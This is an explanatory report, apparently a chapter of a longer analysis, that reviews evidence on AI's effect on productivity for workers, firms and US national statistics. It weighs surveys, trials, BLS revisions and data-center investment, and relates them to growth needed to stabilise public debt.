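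The pattern can reverse when the job is to judge advice rather than follow it. In a 2024 study of entrepreneurs by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, the strongest performers benefited most from AI. AI agents may also help experienced workers more, because someone has to break the work into pieces and notice when the result is wrong. In the 2026 Microsoft rollout, the most junior engineers and the most senior managers gained more than people in the middle.

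The time AI saves depends at least as much on the kind of task as on the worker. It saves the most when a person can check its answer quickly. A programmer can run a test and a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a protein works as predicted.

Finally, people who use the tools more gain more, although cause and effect are hard to separate. Microsoft's engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. They may have used the agent more in weeks when they had many small, easy jobs.

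### What happens to the time scientists save

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that nearly half use AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). That is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, and they spend most of the saved time on more research. The survey, run by economists at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, probably overstates typical use. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the economists recruited participants through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

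Much of the saved time goes into work that then waits for a later stage. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the amount saved on checking AI's work.

A bottleneck limits the gain from AI. Suppose a laboratory takes two days to design a study and eight days to run the experiment, one after the other. If AI halves the design time, each study takes nine days instead of ten, and the laboratory completes 11% more studies a year. But if its only microscope is already busy every day, faster design adds no studies.

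Usage data from OpenAI are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. It may, but not by helping scientists read and write faster if experiments still take as long as before.

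### What self-reports get wrong

In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded (METR 2026). The gap arises partly because people use AI for less important tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, which counts as a large speedup even though nobody would have spent a week on it.

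Even the estimates of value look high. Respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's own trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the respondents' estimates may be right. But METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more, and in the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident they had exaggerated.

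Selection bias makes the problem worse, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and people who like AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Surveys therefore tend to overstate the gains. The same enthusiasm led people to stay out of METR's second experiment, so that trial understated the gains. The true effect on programmers in late 2025 probably lies between the two estimates, but that range is very wide.

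### Hours saved across the whole workforce

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a national survey of AI use, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. In November 2024, workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4%. By August 2025, that average had risen to 1.6%.

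The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, which do not depend on workers' memories. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software development, teaching, accounting and customer support. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours changed no differently from those of non-users. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

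The time savings may still have been real. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the gains reached workers as higher pay, so employers may have kept the rest. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who did not use them. Some teachers, for example, now check whether students wrote their own homework. The data cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents became common. The result is still worrying for public finances, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than profits.

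A small example reproduces the American figures. If 100 people each work 40 hours, they work 4,000 hours. If 26 of them use AI and each saves 2.2 hours, they save 57 hours, or 1.4% of the total. Output rises by about that much only if the savings are real and people fill the freed hours with work of the same value. Suppose the 26 users actually save three-quarters of what they report, and spend a quarter of that time on longer breaks. Then 32 useful hours remain, or 0.8%. The gain is smaller still if part of the extra work has to wait for a reviewer or a laboratory, or if no customer wants it.

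Surveys about saved hours can also understate what AI adds to output. They leave out work that people could not have done without AI, and tasks that an agent completes without anyone thinking of them as time saved.

Even the full 1.4% would be a one-time increase in output. For AI to supply the 1.5 points of extra annual growth needed to hold the debt steady, the share of hours saved would have to rise by about 1.5 points every year. In the nine months from November 2024 to August 2025, it rose by 0.2 points.

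## What AI does to the output of firms

Much of the time workers save with AI has not yet turned into extra sales for their employers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives surveyed in four rich countries said AI had made no difference to sales per employee at their firms. But a study of European companies found a gain of about 4%. About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, most of them for only a few tasks.

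### How a firm can lose what its workers gain

Suppose a studio's ten designers make 1,000 brochures a year and sell them for $1,000 each. Revenue is $1 million, or $100,000 per designer. Then an AI tool halves the time it takes to design a brochure.

If clients order no more brochures than before, the studio still earns $1 million and the designers have idle hours. The owner could lay off five of them, which would double revenue per designer, but the economy gains only if those five find other useful work. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that surveyed firms using AI in the region around St. Louis mostly kept their staff and expanded what those people could produce. That adds to output as long as orders keep up.

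Checking and rework use up some of the time AI saves. If an AI tool saves a designer five hours on a brochure but a senior colleague spends two hours correcting it, the designer would report five hours saved, but the studio gains only three. Workers' own reports tend to miss this extra work when it falls on someone else, such as reviewers who face longer queues of AI-written code.

Other steps may not speed up at all. The client still has to meet the designer, comment on the draft and approve it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, writes that however fast AI drafts or analyzes, two people still have to schedule a meeting and attend it, which takes as long as it did four years ago.

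The studio also has to reorganize. It must train its designers, try tools that turn out to be useless, and rewrite contracts that charge by the hour. During those months it pays for the change and earns little from it, which economists call the productivity J-curve. The economist Serdar Ozkan, whom Lichtenberg interviewed, compared this adjustment to electrification, when factories took several decades to reorganize and retrain their workers.

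### When AI makes the product cheaper

Even if the studio avoids all these problems, its revenue may not rise. Say the designers now make 2,000 brochures a year, but rival studios have the same tool and competition pushes the price down to $500. If clients buy all 2,000, revenue is still $1 million, or $100,000 per designer, although each designer makes twice as many brochures. If clients buy only 1,500, revenue per designer falls to $75,000.

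Ozkan suspects that something like this is already happening to marketing materials and animations. He told Lichtenberg that they are "probably less valuable" as they become more abundant, but he did not measure the effect. It also depends on competition, because a studio that had the tool to itself could keep its price near $1,000 and take the gain as profit.

The extra brochures are still a real gain, because clients get twice as many for the same money. National statistics can record that gain if statisticians notice that the price has halved, which is difficult when every order is different. But the government owes dollars and taxes dollar incomes, which don't rise in this example. If statisticians did record the lower price and the Federal Reserve kept overall inflation at 2%, other prices would rise a little faster and the dollar value of GDP would grow.

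### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. By November 1, 2026, 25.0% said they had, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to a table of the Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) includes a chart of the same survey, with data to early October, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

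The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. Under the narrower definition, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The share slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

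Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of US executives said their firms used AI that same month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but that figure probably comes from customers of the corporate-card company Ramp, who are not a representative sample.

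| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, giving firms with more employees more weight | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms using any AI technology, including robots and self-driving vehicles, giving larger firms more weight | November 2025 | 78% |

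Most of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. In the Census survey, a firm with four employees counts as much as one with 40,000, unless the researchers weight by employment. In the executive survey, a firm counted as an adopter if it used any technology on a list that included robotics and older machine learning.

None of these rates measures how much a firm relies on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 65% used it for three or fewer tasks, usually writing, analyzing documents or searching for information. Some firms had adopted AI but their workers did not use it for their tasks, while workers at other firms used it without their employer having formally decided to adopt it.

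Spending is low as well. In a survey of financial executives, the median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median firm with at least 500 employees planned to spend $300,000 (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*). That comes to $357 per employee a year at small firms and $258 at large ones, and more than half goes to subscriptions, services and training. A company that pays for a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents both count as AI users, but only the second is likely to see a large change in output.

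### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues ran the survey behind the February 2026 headlines that AI had no effect on most firms. Working with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Sydney, they asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. In the February version of the paper, over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment. The figures in the table come from the March revision.

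| | United States | Britain | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain over three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Executives' own use of AI, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On average, the executives estimated the gain so far at 0.29% over three years. The survey offered them only five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and the smallest rise they could choose covered anything up to 5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent would have trouble noticing it and might well have answered "no impact". The result is good evidence that AI has not transformed most firms, but the survey could have missed small gains.

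US executives expect larger productivity gains from AI, totaling 2.3% over three years. That is roughly three-quarters of a point a year, about half of the 1.5 points needed to hold debt at 100% of GDP. They also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, so their firms' output would rise by only about 1.1%. The national gain would be closer to 2.3% if those workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere. The survey also leaves out companies that do not exist yet, which may use AI better than existing ones.

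Past forecasts give some reason to take these seriously. When the executives in these panels predicted faster sales growth, their firms usually grew faster, but each extra point of predicted growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. Firms have also become good at predicting whether they will use AI. But early adopters' reasons for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. British executives still raised their three-year forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% within a year, and their own use of AI rose by about half.

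US employees who were asked the same questions expect AI to raise productivity by just 0.9% over three years. They also expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### Perceived gains and gains in revenue

Baslandze and colleagues, most of them at the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, surveyed 734 financial executives to estimate AI's effect on output per worker in two ways. They asked about the effect directly. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If an executive credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% fewer employees, the implied gain is about 3%.

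*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), the team's March summary, reports that the executives estimated a productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025 when asked directly. Their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Their expectations for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8% overall and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services, where the gains were largest.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects delay, because firms see smoother workflows and better decisions before their revenue rises. They point out that the perceived gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026. But the same executives forecast the 2026 figure, so the match does not show that revenue will rise. The executives may be overestimating the gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Revenue figures for 2026 should help settle the question.

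These gains are also much larger than those in the international survey, where US executives expected 2.3% over three years. Part of the reason may be that Baslandze and colleagues counted every answer of "1 to 5%" as 3%, so an executive who meant 1% was counted as expecting three times that gain. They found similar patterns when they converted the answers in other ways, but the size of the gains is still a rough estimate.

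Revenue per worker can also overstate what AI adds to GDP. GDP counts a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms, and an AI subscription is such a purchase. If the design studio's revenue rises by $30,000 and its AI bill by $20,000, it has added only $10,000 to GDP. The largest implied gains were at firms that used AI to develop products or to find and serve customers, while using it to cut costs had no clear link to gains. Better products add to national output, but winning customers from rivals adds little.

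### What executives tell investors

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) uses public companies' quarterly calls with investors to track how managers talk about AI. Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan collected about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US companies, covering 2000 to 2025. They pulled out every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", together with the sentences around it. A language model then discarded the irrelevant ones, such as remarks about a productive meeting, which left about 911,000 sentences. It sorted these by whether they mentioned AI and whether the productivity gain was past, present or future.

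AI came up in almost none of them before ChatGPT and in roughly 15% by the end of 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the other productivity sentences. The share for AI was the same in 2023 and 2025, so managers were still mostly describing future gains three years after ChatGPT's release.

Managers want investors to be optimistic, and 95% of the sentences about AI described productivity as rising. Their reluctance to claim gains they had already made is more telling as a result, since managers with results to show would have every reason to mention them. Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, reached a similar view in March, when he analyzed the latest earnings season and still found no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption (Lichtenberg, 2026).

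In separate work, Kalyani and Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed found that by 2025, companies that spoke positively about AI had increased their investment much faster than other public companies. The largest technology firms, which are building data centers, account for much of that increase.

### Do firms that adopt AI become more productive?

Comparing companies that do and don't use AI does not directly show how it affects their output, because better firms adopt it first. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher productivity, higher wages and younger directors were more likely to use AI, and many of those firms would have done well without it.

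*AI adoption, productivity and employment* by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) is a serious attempt to get around this problem. The researchers, at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, combined survey answers from about 12,000 EU companies a year with the companies' accounts. The data run from 2019 to 2024.

Among firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year, those using AI had about 16% higher revenue per worker. When the researchers also accounted for each firm's investment, profits, debt and total assets, the gap shrank to 2.8%. Most of the 16% gap would therefore have existed without AI.

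Unmeasured differences between firms could still distort the 2.8% estimate, so the researchers stopped using each European firm's own decision to adopt AI. They matched each European firm with the five most similar US firms in the same industry and size group, and counted it as an adopter if most of those five used AI, whether or not it used AI itself. The idea is that a US company's choice does not depend on whether a particular Spanish manufacturer has a talented manager. By this method, AI raised revenue per worker by 4.1%, with a likely range from close to zero to about 8%. Using value added, which is closer to GDP, the gain was 3.4%. The effect on employment was too small to detect, and average pay was about 3% higher.

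Some of the 4.1% may come from good management rather than AI, because the method would tend to match well-run European firms with well-run US firms, which are more likely to use AI. The researchers picked similar US firms partly by whether they developed new products and whether they used a formal system to monitor performance. Both probably make a firm more productive with or without AI, and the final comparison does not adjust for either.

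The study also defines AI broadly, as "big data analytics and AI", which includes software that automates routine office steps and algorithms that predict demand. Much of the data predates ChatGPT, and all of it predates the coding agents of 2026, so the results are better evidence of the long-run gains from using data well than of the effects of current AI. Medium-sized and large firms gained the most, as did firms that also invested in software, data or training, which fits the idea that firms benefit from AI only after they reorganize around it.

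A 4% gain would matter to a single company. If firms producing half of a country's output adopted AI and each gained 4%, the result would be a one-time 2% rise in national output, which would cover about sixteen months of the extra growth the US debt requires. Further growth would have to come from better tools, or from firms using their existing tools for more than three tasks.

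## Whether AI shows in national productivity statistics

Output per hour in the United States grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. Some economists credit AI, but growth picked up in 2022, when companies were still spending little on it, and some of the largest gains came in industries that use little of it. A rough estimate of AI's contribution in 2025 is a quarter to half of a percentage point, small enough that revisions to the first figures could hide it.

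### How the government measures output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity by dividing inflation-adjusted output by hours worked, including those of the self-employed and unpaid family workers. Its headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. The sector excludes government offices, public schools and nonprofit hospitals. Output per hour in the whole economy matters more for the debt and usually grows more slowly.

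BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the December release, gives productivity growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2026. Output grew at a 4.9% rate and hours did not change. BLS reports each quarter's growth as an annual rate, so productivity actually rose about 1.2% during the quarter, which would compound to 4.9% over four quarters.

Annual rates magnify small errors in the same way. In November BLS had reported 3.6% for the quarter. It later raised the figure, mainly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani 2026, Reuters). Almost all of the productivity revision came from a change of about 0.3% in one quarter's estimated output.

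Other recent revisions lowered estimates of productivity growth. BLS first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut the estimate to 1.8% within weeks, according to Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026).

Even an accurate quarterly figure may be a poor guide to the productivity trend. BLS also reported 4.9% productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025, but the next two quarters came in at 1.8% and 0.3%. Output can jump for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that GDP growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because inventories rose. Firms had produced goods they had not yet sold, and they may produce less later while they sell them.

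Productivity growth over a full year is steadier. For the year to the third quarter of 2026, BLS first estimated 2.1% and then 2.4%. Growth over a whole business cycle is steadier still. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947, so growth has returned to its normal pace after an unusually slow period.

Hours worked have grown by only 0.4% a year since late 2019, so output has grown by 2.7% a year, less than the rate of about 3.3% that would hold debt at 100% of GDP.

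### Workers' share of output at a record low

Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%.

The falling labor share is what one would expect if AI were replacing workers and the owners of the technology were keeping the gains. But the share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, and it had fallen a long way before generative AI existed. Employers could also have held back hiring and pay for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a lower labor share means less tax revenue from the same growth.

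### The case that the gains are already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of customer-support workers, argued in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). BLS had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He reasoned that if almost the same number of people were producing much more, output per hour must have risen. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade.

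The official figures were lower. GDP grew at a rate of only 1.4% in that quarter, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). Floor Daily reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Brynjolfsson overstated the pickup, but 2.1% is still well above the average he compared it with.

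He attributes it to the productivity J-curve, and says the country is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who worked on the theory with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains how the curve arises from the way statisticians count output. Suppose the design studio's ten designers, who usually make 1,000 brochures a year, spend a tenth of their hours one year redesigning their work around AI, and make only 900. Statisticians would have counted a new office as output if the designers had spent that time building one, but they don't count a better way of working, so measured output per hour falls by 10%.

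Suppose that a few years later the studio makes 1,200 brochures in the same hours. Statisticians then credit the whole gain to efficiency, although part of it is the return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later. Syverson and his colleagues found that the understatement may have lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies.

The early dip in measured productivity costs the government money, even if it is partly a result of how productivity is measured. A studio that sells 900 brochures instead of 1,000 has less profit to tax, and an unrecorded improvement does not lower the debt ratio until it raises sales.

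### How long electricity and computers took

Electricity is the usual precedent for AI. Mary Daly's *The AI Moment?* (2026) traces it from Edison's commercial lighting in 1879 and Tesla's motor in the 1880s to the strong productivity growth of 1920 to 1940. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was, which helped only a little. Larger gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines to suit the work.

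Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, sees a similar first step in banks' use of AI to check loan applications. This saves time but leaves the rest of the lending process unchanged. She thinks nobody yet knows whether generative AI will lead firms to reorganize as electricity did.

Computers took less time, but productivity growth still disappointed for years after personal computers became common. It then averaged nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. The Economist notes that much of the revival came from retailers, which used computers to manage deliveries and stock. In 1995 and 1996, official figures showed no acceleration, but later revisions showed that one had begun before 1995.

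Today's figures could be missing an AI boom in the same way. Daly dates the foundations of AI to the 1930s to 1950s, which would put the technology well into its long development, but ChatGPT is only four years old. The J-curve fits weak figures now and strong figures later equally well, and Syverson himself says that years of slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. Because the J-curve is compatible with almost any result, it needs support from other evidence.

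### An acceleration that began before the AI boom

Syverson dates the faster growth in output per hour to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. After the pandemic, Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often, which can move people into more productive work. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), by St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem, points to many kinds of automation. Musalem says firms had invested in automation for several years because labor and other costs were rising quickly.

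AI could still have added to the pickup later. To test this, economists split growth in output per hour into its sources, as BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) does for private businesses outside farming.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for each hour worked | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
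| Total factor productivity | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Total growth, before rounding of the parts | 3.0% | 2.2% |

TFP accounted for most of the slowdown in 2025, even as AI use was spreading. Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that AI is contributing through capital spending but not yet through efficiency. Capital made the largest contribution in 2025, but that contribution was smaller than in 2024. BLS measures firms' whole stock of equipment, buildings and software, so even a surge in data center spending changes the total slowly.

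The San Francisco Fed also adjusts TFP for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines, because a bakery that runs its ovens harder during a busy month makes more bread without becoming better at baking. On this measure, TFP grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed. Almost all the growth in output per hour over that period came from capital, changes in the workforce, or more intensive use of workers and machines.

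TFP growth looks better over a longer period. BLS finds that TFP grew 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. But stabilizing the debt mainly through efficiency would require TFP growth of about 2.5% a year, far above the latest readings.

Capital deepening also raises GDP, so the recent growth can still help the budget despite weak TFP. But this growth is harder to sustain because firms have to keep adding equipment. Musalem thinks a recovery driven by automation and capital is less likely to last.

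The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States had entered a long period of fast productivity growth, like the late 1990s. The probability was 57% based on output per hour through 2025 and 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). Staff at the St. Louis Fed put it at 25% in early 2026. These estimates all predate the strong third quarter.

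The gap between the two San Francisco numbers resembles one from the 1990s. Output per hour began pulling ahead of TFP in mid-1996, and when the economists ran their model on data ending in 1997, it gave rising odds of a boom but no certainty. This makes them cautiously optimistic. A boom can look like this in its early years, but a temporary surge in investment could produce the same gap.

### Fewer workers can raise the average

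Changes in who works can also raise output per hour without making anyone more productive. Suppose a company has five engineers who each produce $100 of output an hour and five laborers who each produce $40. The average is $70. If two laborers leave, the average rises to $77.50, a gain of almost 11%, but total output falls from $700 an hour to $620, which hurts a government trying to outgrow its debt.

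The Economist suspects that something similar happened in 2025. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and employers cut temporary staff. The BLS table accounts for workers' age, education and sex, which captures only part of such a shift.

Immigration may also distort the count of hours. BLS takes its hours mainly from a survey of employers and corrects the survey once a year against their unemployment insurance filings. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) argues that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the survey but leave them out of the filings, which require Social Security numbers. The correction would then remove people who are still working, making hours look too low and output per hour too high.

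This matters for Brynjolfsson's estimate because he relied on the cut in the 2025 job figures, which came largely from the yearly correction. Nobody has measured how many working immigrants that correction removed from the figures. The Productivity Institute still estimates that output per hour is now growing at a trend rate of 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019.

### Which industries speeded up

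If AI were driving the pickup, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed compared the share of firms using AI in each industry with the industry's growth in output per hour from late 2023 to mid-2025. In industries where AI use was ten percentage points higher, output per hour grew about two percentage points a year faster. Differences in AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth among industries.

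That is a moderate link, and the cause could run either way, because fast-growing industries may have more money to try new tools. AI use is barely related to which industries drove the national pickup, accounting for only about 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution changed from the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which includes software and uses far more AI.

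An industry's contribution to national productivity growth depends on its share of the economy as well as its own productivity growth. If an industry makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity growth rises by four percentage points, it adds 0.2 points to national growth, the same as a one-point rise in an industry that makes up 20%. Software firms could therefore be making large gains with AI without changing the national figure much.

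The gains since 2022 also came from a small group of industries. Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from weakest to strongest, and the running total stayed below zero until they had covered about 64% of the economy. Narrow gains can still matter. BEA (2026) calculates that computer and electronics makers produced over a quarter of the country's TFP growth from 1997 to 2024, with about 1.5% of its output.

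Syverson ran a similar test on sectors over a longer period. Productivity growth sped up more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large acceleration. Leaving it out more than doubled the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the result on "thin statistical ice". Much of the productivity gain from computing eventually appeared in retail, which is another reason to include it.

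BEA looked at the 11 industries with the highest reported AI use, including software publishing, computer services and film. Nine had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole from 2021 to 2024, though BEA does not claim AI was the cause. Computer services and software publishing were already among the larger sources of TFP growth since 1997, so beating the average is weak evidence of an AI effect. National TFP growth was slightly slower from 2021 to 2024 than from 1997 to 2021. The economy grew faster in those years because people worked more.

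The St. Louis Fed also compared industries by how much time workers say AI saves them. Industries with one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points faster relative to their pre-pandemic trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. That is too large to be AI's effect alone, since saving 1% of hours would raise output by only about 1%. Industries that save more time with AI probably also differ in other ways that help them grow.

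### Building data centers and using them

AI has raised GDP through spending on construction and equipment. A new data center counts as investment when companies build it, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that spending on data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, The Economist reported.

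Much of the equipment is imported, however. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. GDP rises by only $4 billion, because imports are another country's output. A share like Furman's is therefore too high unless it subtracts imports. Hamilton made the same point about the third quarter of 2026, when AI investment was again very large but its net contribution was more modest. Spending on computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% in that quarter and total business investment at 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

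The boom also takes workers and materials from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites reports that firms cannot find construction workers and notes that investment in buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Home building is shrinking too. Without the AI boom, some of this work would have gone ahead, so growth would have fallen by less than the amount data centers contributed.

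But AI also adds to demand in ways the investment figures leave out. Musalem notes that the high share prices of AI companies have made households wealthier, and wealthier households spend more. Baker thinks this leaves the economy vulnerable to a collapse in those prices.

Investment spending adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If the company builds an identical data center next year, GDP stays $4 billion higher than before but does not grow again. If it builds nothing, GDP falls back. A finished data center raises output per hour somewhat, because it earns a lot and employs few people, but this is capital deepening. Growth stays higher only if the businesses that rent its computers keep finding better ways to use them.

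### What the statistics can miss

AI's effect would be hard to detect even in accurate figures, because it is probably still small. In The Economist's rough calculation, the share of working hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Multiplying this 1.6-point increase by a productivity gain of 15% to 30% in those hours gives between a quarter and half of a percentage point of extra productivity growth over the year. The Economist calls this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. AI agents may have raised the figure in 2026. By comparison, BLS revised a single quarter's annualized growth by 1.3 points and a full year's growth by 0.3.

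The statistics also depend on estimates that can each be wrong. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that output per hour combines figures for spending, prices and hours worked. Prices are the hardest to measure for a technology like AI. If a law firm charges the same fee for a better contract, statisticians should record more output, but they can rarely measure the improvement. If AI makes a product cheaper, as with the design studio's brochures, they have to notice the lower price. Chip prices add to the difficulty, since prices for computers and related equipment had been falling and then rose at a rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

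Firms' spending on AI can be hard to identify because, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis notes, some AI comes inside ordinary software subscriptions. If a subscription improves without being recorded as a larger input, the extra output shows up as higher total factor productivity (TFP). This would overstate TFP, while unrecorded spending on reorganization understates it in the early years.

Finally, large productivity gains in one industry can raise national productivity by much less. In Musalem's account, if AI makes software much cheaper and people don't want much more of it, they spend more on things like nursing or restaurant meals, where output per hour rises slowly. Workers move to those industries too, making them a larger part of the economy.

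### Which data would tell the explanations apart

TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines is probably the most useful single figure. If it rises along with output per hour for several quarters, investment and overtime alone cannot explain the growth in output per hour. Brynjolfsson himself wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

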